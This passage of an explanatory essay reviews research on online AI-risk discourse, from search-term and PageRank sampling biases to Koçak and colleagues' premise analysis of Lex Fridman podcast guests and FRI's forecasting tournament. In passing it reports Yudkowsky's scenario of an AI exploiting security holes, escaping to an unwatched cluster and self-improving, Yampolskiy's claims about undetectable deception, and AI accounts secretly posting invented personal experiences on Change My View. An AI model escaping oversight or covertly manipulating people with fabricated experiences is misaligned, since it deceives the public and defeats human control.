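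Many LinkedIn posts praised Altman as a lone genius, speculated about superintelligence, or said that AI needed rules but that the industry should write them. X had more criticism, including demands for governments to act and complaints about racism in technology companies. Stanusch and Rogers treat this as a difference between the platforms, but it could easily come from the searches. Searching for "AI justice" and "AI harms" finds organisations that criticise the industry, while searching for Altman's name on a networking site finds people who want to be associated with him.

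Search terms also influenced the results of an exploratory study of Reddit posts, published on the EA Forum. Its author collected 7,178 posts from late January to the start of March 2026 using 40 search phrases, then removed off-topic communities. Software grouped the remaining 6,374 posts by meaning into 23 recognisable topics, including job losses, regulation, distrust of AI companies and machine consciousness. The largest topic held only about 10% of posts, and the author concluded that Reddit has several overlapping conversations about AI safety rather than one. But the search phrases included "AI replace jobs", "EU AI Act" and "red teaming LLM", so separate clusters about jobs, regulation and technical testing were almost guaranteed.

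### How a ranking finds authorities

In another exploratory forum post, *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) tried to identify the people AI insiders pay attention to. They started with about 50 X accounts that they thought focused on high-quality discussion of AI, checked whom those accounts followed, added more accounts and repeated the process. They ranked the accounts with a method similar to PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages.

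PageRank gives an account a high score if other high-scoring accounts follow it. Imagine someone who opens a random account, clicks on one of the accounts it follows, then on one that the second account follows, and so on, occasionally starting again somewhere random. An account's score is the share of time this person spends on it. For account $i$ in a network of $n$ accounts, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{1-d}{n} + d\sum_{j\ \text{follows}\ i}\frac{s_j}{k_j},$$

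where $k_j$ is the number of accounts that $j$ follows and $d$, usually 0.85, is the chance of clicking onwards instead of starting again. A follow from a well-connected researcher who follows 50 people therefore counts for much more than one from an unknown user who follows 5,000.

The ranking can only count follows from accounts already in the network, so the starting accounts affect who looks authoritative. Suppose two communities of AI writers each have a star, whom 20% of their own community and 2% of the other community follow. If 45 of the 50 starting accounts come from the first community, the two stars can expect this many followers among them:

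$$45 \times 0.20 + 5 \times 0.02 = 9.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 45 \times 0.02 + 5 \times 0.20 = 1.9.$$

The first star looks nearly five times as popular as the second, but both would have 5.5 followers if the sample started with 25 accounts from each community. If the researchers then add the most-followed accounts, most will come from the first community and will also follow its star. Expanding the network much further could reduce this advantage, but keeping only the top accounts may remove the second community before that happens.

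Brooks and Dupuis also used AI to score how relevant each account was, and excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. These choices make sense for finding people whom specialists read, but they leave out some of the people with the largest audiences. A separate ranking of organisations put the start-up Thinking Machines and the NeurIPS conference above Meta's AI account. "Authority" in these rankings means attention from a particular group of insiders, who may follow people they disagree with.

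Brooks and Dupuis collected about 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts. They used AI to summarise each person's views, then used the summaries to sort people into five groups: those who think institutions and engineering can make AGI safe, those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, those who want to build AGI as fast as possible, supporters of open-source AI, and sceptics of the current approach. These groups are a plausible description of the people in the sample, but their sizes are weak evidence of how common each view is elsewhere. A good test would be to start again from 50 accounts chosen by somebody with a different outlook and see how many of the top 250 stayed the same. Brooks and Dupuis don't report doing this.

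In *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026), researchers built a Twitter network starting from people who discussed security and privacy. They found eight large communities, all engaged with the subject, and concluded that the discussion was confined to a bubble. They may be right, but a network built this way is likely to contain many people interested in the subject even if the discussion also extends well beyond them.

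Researchers can check whether a pattern in a network is unusual by comparing the network with shuffled versions of it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does this with links between papers' authors rather than posts. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, and removing 100 authors damaged the connections much more than in the shuffled networks. This suggests that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, though it doesn't show how those people argue on X.

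### Sorting posts by topic

One of the more careful forum studies examined how discussion of AI risk on LessWrong changed after ChatGPT's release. The researchers took 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after. After reading a selection, they distinguished abstract risks, such as a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, from tangible ones, such as criminals using existing systems to write malware. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, and software labelled each post by the set it resembled more. The share labelled tangible rose from 28.5% to 39.5%.

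Three people also read 40 of the posts and agreed on a label for each, and the software matched 85% of those labels. If software labels each post correctly with probability $q$, whichever kind of post it is, a true change of $\Delta$ in the share appears as

$$(2q-1)\Delta.$$

With $q = 0.85$, the measured rise of 11 percentage points would mean a true rise of about 16, so random errors make a change look smaller than it is. But errors that become more common in one direction can make a change appear where there was none, and this study has a likely source of them. One of the example sentences for tangible risk was about jailbreaking ChatGPT. Posts could mention ChatGPT only after it existed, and those that did would have looked a little more "tangible" whatever they said. Removing product names and labelling the posts again would show how much of the rise remained.

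The same researchers concluded that LessWrong hadn't split into ideological camps, because up to 94% of authors wrote about both kinds of risk. That figure is hard to reconcile with the post labels. At most 39.5% of the 884 posts, or about 349, were labelled tangible, so at most 349 of the roughly 454 authors (77%) could have written one. The researchers must therefore have counted some posts as both kinds or left out some authors. Abstract and tangible risks are also topics rather than positions, so an author could write about both while believing that neither matters.

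### Why sentiment is not stance

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, and stance is the position its writer takes on a particular claim. Someone who writes "I'm terrified that regulators will strangle AI" expresses negative sentiment but supports AI development. Someone who writes "Wonderful news, they're finally pausing" expresses positive sentiment but may be very worried about extinction.

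Researchers at the University of Rochester measured sentiment but described the result as polarisation. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from the six months after ChatGPT's release for *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, published in *Telematics and Informatics*. They counted emotional words in seven technical forums and three non-technical ones, and found both more positive words and more negative words in the technical forums. The university announced in an article about the study, *Who is more polarized about AI*, that the tech community was more strongly divided than the general public.

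The differences in the preprint were tiny. Technical forums used about one more negative emotional word per thousand words than non-technical forums, and about one more positive emotional word per two thousand. The non-technical forums were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, which grew up around Scott Alexander's blog. These hardly represent the general public. Among the technical comments, 44% came from r/singularity alone.

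More positive and negative emotion doesn't show that people disagree, because one person can feel both. In a 2023 interview with another research team, an AI professional said of a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time." A forum full of people who felt as she did would contain many positive and negative words, even if they all agreed.

Stance also has several parts. Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposes describing statements about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which roughly mean whether AI is good or bad, how well it works and where it is heading. A person who calls AI a useless fraud and one who calls it an unstoppable killer are both negative about it, but they disagree about its effectiveness and trajectory. Sentiment analysis would group LeCun's dismissal of language models with Yudkowsky's warnings.

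The popularity of posts is also hard to interpret. *Memes > Doom*, a newsletter article about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, reports that videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by three to one, and that existential risk made up only 8% of the resisting content. But the largest category of videos counted as positive was memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas, which don't reveal what their makers think about extinction. The article itself calls sentiment "a crude object", and a reader added that watching a video doesn't mean endorsing it.

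Hostile posts don't show that a population is polarised, because a few people may have written most of them. Suppose 1,000 people discuss AI, of whom 20 write 50 hostile posts each and the other 980 write one mild post each. Slightly more than half of the posts are hostile, but only 2% of the people wrote them. Activity also varies between real forums. In Qi and colleagues' data, r/aiwars, a forum for arguing about AI, had 4.9 comments per author, compared with 1.3 on r/technology, so counting comments gives the average r/aiwars author nearly four times as much weight. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting each author once, but that still leaves out people who read the argument without posting.

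### Checking the labels and asking people

Human readers often disagree about what a post means, so researchers should have at least two people label the same sample. Simple agreement is misleading because two people guessing at random would agree quite often. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. The readers in the LessWrong study agreed 80.1% of the time, and their kappa implies that about 48.3% agreement would have happened by chance:

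$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.801-0.483}{1-0.483} \approx 0.62.$$

Qi and colleagues had two readers decide only whether comments were positive, neutral or negative. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Stance on AI risk is probably harder to judge, because readers must interpret sarcasm, jargon and claims that depend on earlier posts. Stanusch and Rogers report no test of whether a second reader would have found the same themes.

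People need to check the final write-up as well. Brooks and Dupuis also compared Bluesky with Truth Social, as stand-ins for the American left and right, and reported that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI. A commenter pointed out that their graph seemed to show that 64% as "somewhat negative". Brooks and Dupuis had also noticed that the AI sometimes took jokes literally and cited posts that meant the opposite of what it inferred. One of them accurately described the work as fairly low-effort and exploratory, but a better analysis may well still find almost no enthusiasm for AI on Bluesky.

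Researchers can use interviews to learn what people meant and why some of them say nothing. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts and 371,312 newspaper articles. They then used the topics as prompts in 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. They identified three debates: whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether its development should slow down or speed up.

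Anthis and colleagues labelled one of their Twitter topics "Existential Risk". It grouped "wipe out" with "utopia" because people use the two in similar contexts. Software that groups words this way can't distinguish hope from fear, but an interviewer can ask people what they mean. Interviews can also uncover reactions that people don't post on X, such as one interviewee's comment that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely". Participants who discussed the morality of AI tended to emphasise either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. This pattern is a useful lead, but it can't be taken as a measurement of the profession because participants were recruited through LinkedIn events and one person coded all the interviews.

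| Study | Material | Main finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and Rogers | about 3,600 X and LinkedIn posts, 2023–24 | more criticism of the industry on X | peer-reviewed |
| Qi and colleagues | 33,912 Reddit comments, 2022–23 | slightly more emotional words in technical forums | peer-reviewed |
| Anthis and colleagues | tweets, newspapers and 57 interviews, 2018–24 | three recurring debates | peer-reviewed |
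| Brooks and Dupuis | about 400,000 X posts, plus Bluesky and Truth Social | five groups of insiders on X | exploratory forum post |
| LessWrong study | 884 posts, 2021–23 | more discussion of tangible risks after ChatGPT | forum post |
| Reddit clustering | 6,374 posts, early 2026 | 23 topics, none dominant | exploratory forum post |

### What a direct test of expertise signals would have to code

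None of these studies tests whether expertise signals change how people argue. A direct test would take pairs of posts and replies about AI risk and record whether anyone claims a credential, whether anyone attacks one, and whether the reply addresses the original post's claim. A limited search of preprints found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere.

Suppose a professor of computer vision posts that safety tests can't catch an AI that hides its goals. Coders might label some invented replies like this:

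| Reply | Claims a credential | Attacks a credential | Addresses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I work at an AI company and this is wrong." | yes | no | no |
| "You haven't trained a model in ten years." | no | yes | no |
| "Some tests look inside the model, so hiding its answers isn't enough." | no | no | yes |
| "This isn't your field, and some tests now look inside the model." | no | yes | yes |

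In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) sorted claims to authority into six types, including credentials, personal experience and outside sources. They looked for these in 1,532 comments that AI accounts had secretly posted on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. Only 3.9% of the comments cited credentials, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience, so a study of expertise signals that looked only for degrees and job titles could miss most claims to authority. The accounts had invented their experiences, and coders who record such claims often can't tell whether they are true.

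Coders can also label personal attacks fairly reliably. *Before Name-calling* (2018) reports that paid online workers agreed with Change My View's moderators on about 88% of comments when judging whether they were personal attacks. But some challenges to expertise are reasonable. *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013) lists six questions that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed asking about an appeal to expert opinion, including whether the expert's field is the relevant one. That question is a good reply to a professor whose only argument is "trust me, I'm a professor", but it doesn't address any reasons the professor gives. Coders therefore need to record what the original post relied on.

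The last label, whether a reply addresses the claim, is the hardest to assign because coders who agree with a reply may think it does. Researchers should recruit coders from both sides and hide the posters' names and credentials from them for this label. They could also write out the original claim before anyone judges the reply, using methods like those *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses to extract premises from podcast interviews.

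Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of replies that address the claim when the post displays a credential. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about this many replies in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55}{0.10^2} \approx 390.$$

Replies in the same thread tend to resemble one another, so the researchers would need more of them than if the replies were independent. With 20 replies per thread and a correlation of 0.1 between them, they would need 2.9 times as many, or about 1,100 in each group. Two people could label that many in a few weeks.

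Even then, a difference might not be due to the credential. Famous experts attract more strangers, and strangers may be ruder regardless of the expert's credentials. As with persuasion, separating the effects of fame and credentials takes an experiment that varies only the author's description. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with 180 people in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, and found that adding "Dr." or "MD" to a display name made medical posts more credible. But they asked participants for ratings, not replies. To test directly whether a title makes people respond to the argument or to the person making it, researchers could ask consenting participants to reply to a post about AI risk, then code the replies without knowing which description each participant saw.

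## Finding the points of disagreement in what people say

To judge whether a reply addresses an argument, a reader has to know what the argument depends on. In *Why They Disagree*, the management scholars Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to work this out for public arguments about AI. They used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman Podcast into separate steps, then looked for the steps at which optimists and pessimists first disagreed. The first version appeared in 2025 and a much larger one in September 2026. They concluded that disagreements about extinction are mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values.

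### Five types of premise

A premise is a statement that someone uses to support a conclusion. Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. The examples in the table come from their reconstructions of what Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy told Fridman.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | what a term means | Existential risk means that humanity is destroyed (Yampolskiy) |
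| Present fact | what is or was the case | Current AI systems already behave in unintended ways (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | what will happen | Society will improve its safeguards as AI becomes more capable (LeCun) |
| Cause | what leads to what | Gradual development gives people time to make AI safe (LeCun) |
| Value | what is good or bad | It would be bad for humanity to be destroyed (Yampolskiy) |

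A premise counts as a present fact if the speaker asserts it about the present or past without giving a cause, even if it is false or disputed. The 2025 version labelled two such premises as facts: LeCun's premise that engineers can control AI's behaviour through design, and Yampolskiy's premise that nobody can control superintelligence.

Speakers reach conclusions by combining claims, inferring one claim from another, or judging whether what they describe is good or bad. Yampolskiy, for example, combines the claim that superintelligence poses an existential risk with a definition of existential risk, and infers that AI could cause human extinction. He also judges that extinction would be bad, which makes his prediction a warning.

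### From 493 episodes to 9,182 pairs

Koçak and colleagues used software to summarise what each guest said about AI in 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, leaving out Fridman's own opinions. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, independently rewrote each guest's arguments as conclusions with supporting premises. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions and settled on one. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI.

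The models also added premises that the speakers had left out, and marked these as unstated. This was done on the assumption that each speaker was trying to be coherent. For example, if a guest says that AI could kill everyone and that people should therefore stop building it, the argument needs the premise that killing everyone would be bad. In the 2025 version, about 96% of arguments had at least one unstated premise. Guests stated nearly all of their facts but only about half of their causal premises and fewer than one in ten of their values.

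Two people then checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments. They found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check covered only this stage of the work.

Eighty-seven of the conclusions about existential risk were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, which gave 9,182 pairs. Two people can reach different conclusions because they are talking about different things, so the researchers used the same three models to check whether each pair conflicted, and 82% did. The next step was to list the points of disagreement in each pair and separate the roots, which don't depend on any other disagreement in the pair, from the derivatives, which follow from a root.

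Marc Andreessen argues that claims about AI killing everyone are untestable and contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how it could happen, with an AI finding security holes, moving to a computer cluster that nobody is watching closely, and improving itself until it can kill everyone. The models found four disagreements between them, two of which were roots. These were whether such arguments can be tested and whether the escape story is coherent. The two men also disagree about how likely AI is to destroy humanity, but the models classed that as a result of their disagreement about the escape.

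### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The 2025 version reconstructs LeCun's argument from 12 premises. In this reconstruction, human-level AI needs advances in memory, reasoning, planning and understanding of the world, so it will arrive through gradual progress in several abilities, which leaves time for safety work. LeCun also holds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can design how an AI behaves. Engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects them to make AI safe the same way. He concludes that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence is implausible.

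Yampolskiy argues from 31 premises that catastrophe is likely and that nobody can adequately control the risk. He claims that the damage an AI can do grows with its ability, and that defenders have to protect against an unlimited number of attacks while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He also claims that nobody can test for dangers they haven't thought of, or prove that a system isn't deceiving them. In his view, one failure could be fatal to humanity, and preventing it would require a global pause, but countries and companies have too much reason to continue.

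Much of what LeCun and Yampolskiy say doesn't conflict. Yampolskiy can accept that human-level AI requires planning, and LeCun can accept that human extinction would be bad. The 2025 version allowed only one root disagreement per pair of people, and for these two the models selected whether people can control advanced AI at all. The 2026 version allows several. It lists seven disagreements between them, including three roots, which concern two questions: whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

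The newer analysis fits the interviews better, because Yampolskiy gives reasons for thinking control is impossible rather than simply assuming it. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that someone whose account gets hacked can change the password and move on, but with superintelligence "you only get one chance". He also says its developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century.

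He also accepts more gradual progress than his reputation suggests. He told Fridman that defenders could keep up with AI for a while, until the gap in ability became too large. A dangerous system might wait a decade while it gathered resources. But he also imagined a nine-month training run in which a model becomes superintelligent after two months and nobody tests it until the end. So he and LeCun disagree less about whether progress will be gradual than about whether people will have time to notice a danger and fix it.

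LeCun's comparison with jet engines also assumes that engineers will survive the early crashes and learn from them. Yampolskiy doubts that people would learn the right lesson even from accidents they survived. He compares small AI accidents to vaccines. After an accident that killed 12 people, he says, the public would see that everyone else was still alive and carry on as before.

### What the pairs disagreed about

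The table covers the 7,477 pairs that Koçak and colleagues included in their analysis of disagreements about existential risk. For each pair, they calculated the share of root disagreements of each type, then averaged these shares across the pairs.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Baseline | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 | +6.4 to +16.9 |
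| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 | +11.1 to +19.0 |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 | −23.5 to −15.6 |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 | −7.9 to −2.7 |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 | −3.9 to +1.5 |

The baseline is the share each type would have if roots were spread evenly over everything the guests said. It is needed because people who talk mostly about causes will disagree mostly about causes, even if nothing about causes is especially controversial. For pair $i$, let $O_{t,i}$ and $P_{t,i}$ be the number of premises of type $t$ in the optimistic and pessimistic arguments, and let $O_i$ and $P_i$ be the total number of premises in each. With $N$ pairs, the baseline for type $t$ is

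$$b_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_{t,i}+P_{t,i}}{O_i+P_i}.$$

In the 2025 version, LeCun and Yampolskiy had 43 premises between them, of which 20 (47%) were present facts and eight (19%) were causes.

Forecasts were the root of disagreement 2.4 times as often as the baseline, compared with 1.4 times for causes. Present facts made up well over a third of what guests said but less than a fifth of the roots of disagreement. This may be because guests mostly use facts that their opponents would accept, such as that people can jailbreak current models, and then disagree about what follows from them.

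The confidence intervals are wide for a study of thousands of pairs because the pairs overlap. Each optimistic conclusion appears in up to 106 pairs, so a single odd argument can affect the results for all of them. To allow for this, Koçak and colleagues 2,000 times drew a new set of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions at random, with repeats, and recalculated the differences for the pairs they formed. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the 2,000 recalculated differences. Treating the pairs as independent would have made the interval for causes about six times narrower.

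Even these intervals are probably a little too narrow, since some guests contributed several conclusions and the calculation treats those as independent. They also don't account for any mistakes the models made in labelling the disagreements.

### AI as designed and AI as emergent

Koçak and colleagues think one contrast underlies most of the causal disagreements. Some people see AI as an artefact that behaves as its designers intend, or that they can correct if it doesn't. Others see it as the product of an emergent process whose results the designers can't fully anticipate. In the 2025 version, the researchers reduced 518 causal disagreements to 63 questions, grouped these into 12 themes, and saw this contrast in every theme. For example, one side thinks the danger comes from people who misuse AI, while the other thinks it comes from the nature of advanced AI itself.

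To present the view that AI is designed, Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun wrote that AI "is not something that just happens. We build it." Yampolskiy answered that this was true when programmers wrote explicit rules. Today, he said, developers set up a model, feed it data and computing power as if watering a plant, and then spend years finding out what has grown. Fridman suggested that developers might still know roughly how capable the result could be. Yampolskiy replied that even if there is a limit, it might be far above human ability.

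Both descriptions are partly right. Developers choose the data, the training method and the tests, and then discover abilities they didn't plan. Brewers and plant breeders also control processes they haven't designed in detail, so Yampolskiy needs a further argument that AI will escape control. LeCun needs a further argument too, because choosing how to train a system doesn't guarantee that it will behave as intended. The contrast describes well what many people are arguing about, but it could also fit almost any argument about a new technology. The researchers also grouped the questions into themes by hand.

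They hope that identifying the type of disagreement will help people resolve it, using research for disagreements about causes and negotiation for disagreements about values. But they concede in the 2025 version that research could directly test only a few of the causal questions, such as what effect regulation has. For others it could narrow the range of possible answers, and for some it could do very little. Claims about what happens after people lose control of a superintelligence are especially hard to test safely.

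### Jobs and relationships

The same procedure gave different results for other subjects. On jobs, roughly a third of the opposed pairs conflicted. Forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements, causes 37.8% and values only 6.7%. Some of these disagreements should be much easier to settle than the ones about extinction. For example, the economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all the jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace much routine office work and that job losses would speed up after about five years. Researchers can already measure whether Krugman was right, and can check Lee's forecast once enough time has passed.

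On relationships between people and AI, values made up 29.6% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI companions reduce loneliness and said that 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman didn't dispute figures like that, but he preferred human company and objected to AI replacing it, so better measurements of users' moods wouldn't settle their disagreement. However, guests also mentioned values more often when they discussed relationships. The share of roots was 4 points above the baseline (confidence interval −9 to +17), so the study doesn't show that values caused more disagreement than their frequency would predict.

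### Whether values really matter less

The finding that values matter less in the debate about extinction applies only to root disagreements. Values made up 16.1% of all disagreements about existential risk, close to the 16.6% the baseline predicts, but the models more often classified disagreements about values as following from something else.

This may be because speakers generally describe an outcome before they call it good or bad, so a disagreement about values tends to come after one about causes. If one guest says AI will cure diseases and another says it will kill everyone, they will disagree about whether to welcome it, even if they have the same values.

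Unstated values are a bigger problem. The models will tend to fill gaps with uncontroversial premises, such as that humanity's destruction would be bad. In the 2025 version of Yampolskiy's argument, the models supplied all five of his values, and they supplied none for LeCun, so the two could hardly disagree about values. A real difference, such as how much risk to the living is worth taking for the sake of people not yet born, might never appear.

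Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave values out because they regard them as obvious or widely shared. They also point out that the method does identify disagreements about values when they appear, as with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect automation to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether new jobs will solve the problem without government help. The other two are about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for emergency action.

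These examples are good evidence that the method can detect values when speakers state them, as Altman did when he described the change as desirable and Huberman did when he said he preferred human company. They don't show that the models can recover a disagreement when both speakers leave their values unstated.

Some guests' values do differ sharply on extinction. Four argued that machines could carry life from Earth to other planets even if humans died out, which the study counts as an optimistic argument. Another thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting with the universe. Yampolskiy told Fridman about people who ask why anyone should have a "pro-human bias". A pessimist could accept all of these predictions and still be appalled. Such arguments are rare among the 87 optimistic conclusions, so they have little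 effect on the average.

### How far to trust the models

After the first stage, the only check on the models was whether they agreed with one another. Both of the models that did the initial work found 74% of the final disagreements about existential risk, and when they found the same disagreement, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. Both matched the final decision on whether a disagreement was a root in 72.5% of cases. This is decent agreement on a difficult task, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, just as experts who read the same essays can.

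In an earlier study, Koçak and colleagues found that language models could identify the source of a conflict in a short written scenario nearly as well as people could, but too often attributed conflicts to differences over causes. If the same mistake occurred in the new study, and one in seven of its causal roots were really about values, values would rise from 11.1% to 16.8% of roots, slightly above their baseline. Causes would still make up 34%, and causes and forecasts together 60%. So a fairly small error could remove the finding about values but not the finding that causes and forecasts are the main source of disagreement.

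The differences between the paper's two versions support the same judgement. The 2025 version used fewer episodes and older premises, and it allowed only one root per pair.

| Type of premise | Share of roots, 2025 version | Share of roots, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| Value | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 17.3% | 4.0% |

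The shares for causes, forecasts and facts hardly changed, but the share for values rose ninefold and the share for definitions fell by three-quarters. The paper's figures for values and definitions therefore depend heavily on the procedure, which matters when quoting them.

The five types also don't include disagreements about evidence. Andreessen's main complaint is that the arguments for extinction aren't testable, and the models labelled this a disagreement about a present fact. When the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed about whether it makes sense to give extinction a probability, the models labelled the disagreement epistemological, and the researchers changed the label to values. They relabelled only 11 of about 19,500 disagreements in this way, so the totals hardly changed. But many more disagreements about evidence could be labelled as disagreements about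 facts or causes, and people who disagree about what counts as evidence won't be persuaded by the same research.

### One podcast and one host

Fridman chose his guests, many of them influential, for a programme about science and technology. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and about 88% of those guests were men. Academics and technology executives are used to arguing about how things work. Fridman has interviewed fewer campaigners and government officials, who might have talked more about fairness or about who has the right to impose a risk on everyone else.

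Koçak and colleagues chose the Lex Fridman Podcast partly because having the same host throughout makes the interviews easier to compare, but it also means that one person's interests influence all of them. In the interview with Yampolskiy, Fridman repeatedly argues that progress will be incremental enough for people to see dangers coming. The researchers left his opinions out of the analysis, but they couldn't remove the effect of his questions, and whether progress will be gradual enough was one of the roots they found. Repeating the analysis with another host, or with unprompted essays, would show how much the host influenced the results.

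The study also has to label each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Eight guests argued that the real danger is people misusing AI, which the study counts as optimism about existential risk. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun similarly calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He favours open-source AI partly for that reason. Yampolskiy is also worried about AI but wants the opposite policy, comparing the release of powerful models to giving weapons to psychopaths.

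In most of the 9,182 pairs, the two people never spoke to each other on the podcast, and researchers compared their arguments afterwards. One pair is Alex Garland, who directed the film *Ex Machina*, and the political commentator Tucker Carlson. Another is Cronin and the comedian Duncan Trussell. In the study, each of these pairs counts as much as LeCun and Yampolskiy, who have argued with each other on Facebook.

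Some of the pairs are also years apart, since the podcast began in 2018. Ten guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. If one of them said so in 2019 and a pessimist said the opposite in 2025, they may have been responding to different evidence, and the first guest might have agreed with the pessimist by 2025. Across all AI topics, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release. A simple check would be to compare only interviews recorded within a year of each other and see how many of the disagreements about forecasts remain.

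### Reasons people give and reasons they have

Koçak and colleagues analyse the arguments people make in public, and say they neither assume the arguments are sincere nor explain where the differences come from. A job, a friendship or a dislike of "doomers" might lead a guest to doubt that AI is dangerous, and the guest might then find a causal argument that supports the doubt. The models would still correctly record a disagreement about causes.

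Values could also influence people's beliefs about causes. Kahan and colleagues found that Americans' values affected which scientists they accepted as experts on climate change. Two people with different values could therefore argue only about evidence, and an analysis of their arguments would find no disagreement about values, even though their values had determined which evidence they trusted. The root of an argument, meaning the point it logically depends on, may not be what led the person to believe the conclusion.

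A root disagreement also isn't necessarily a crux. LeCun and Yampolskiy have three root disagreements, so settling one would leave two others, and either man might keep his conclusion for a reason he never mentioned to Fridman. To find out, somebody would have to ask them what would change their minds. One adversarial collaboration asked opponents such questions and reached a similar finding about where they disagreed.

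Separate interviews also can't show whether people answer one another's arguments. Fridman made LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement a little more direct by reading out LeCun's post, but LeCun wasn't there to respond to the comparison with a plant. The two men's exchanges on Facebook would be better evidence of whether either addresses the other's reasons. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he has "a lot of fun" with those debates, and that he could not make a case that LeCun was right.

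## What happens when opponents examine their disagreement together

Researchers can also pay opponents to work on their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100, and FRI gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments.

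The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period) and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. After months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

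The two groups often agreed about the near future, but they differed on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts expected it in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. This slightly favours the experts, but only on how fast AI improves.

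In July 2023 Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months split among a dozen subjects was too little time to absorb those arguments. By then FRI had run a second project, which gives some idea of whether he was right.

### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second project, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later presented it in the journal *Risk Analysis*. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI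 safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the probability above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

Participants argued on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each summarised the other's view and both looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics spent longer partly because FRI asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and arranged three question sessions for them with people worried about AI risk. It assigned the concerned group no comparable reading by sceptics.

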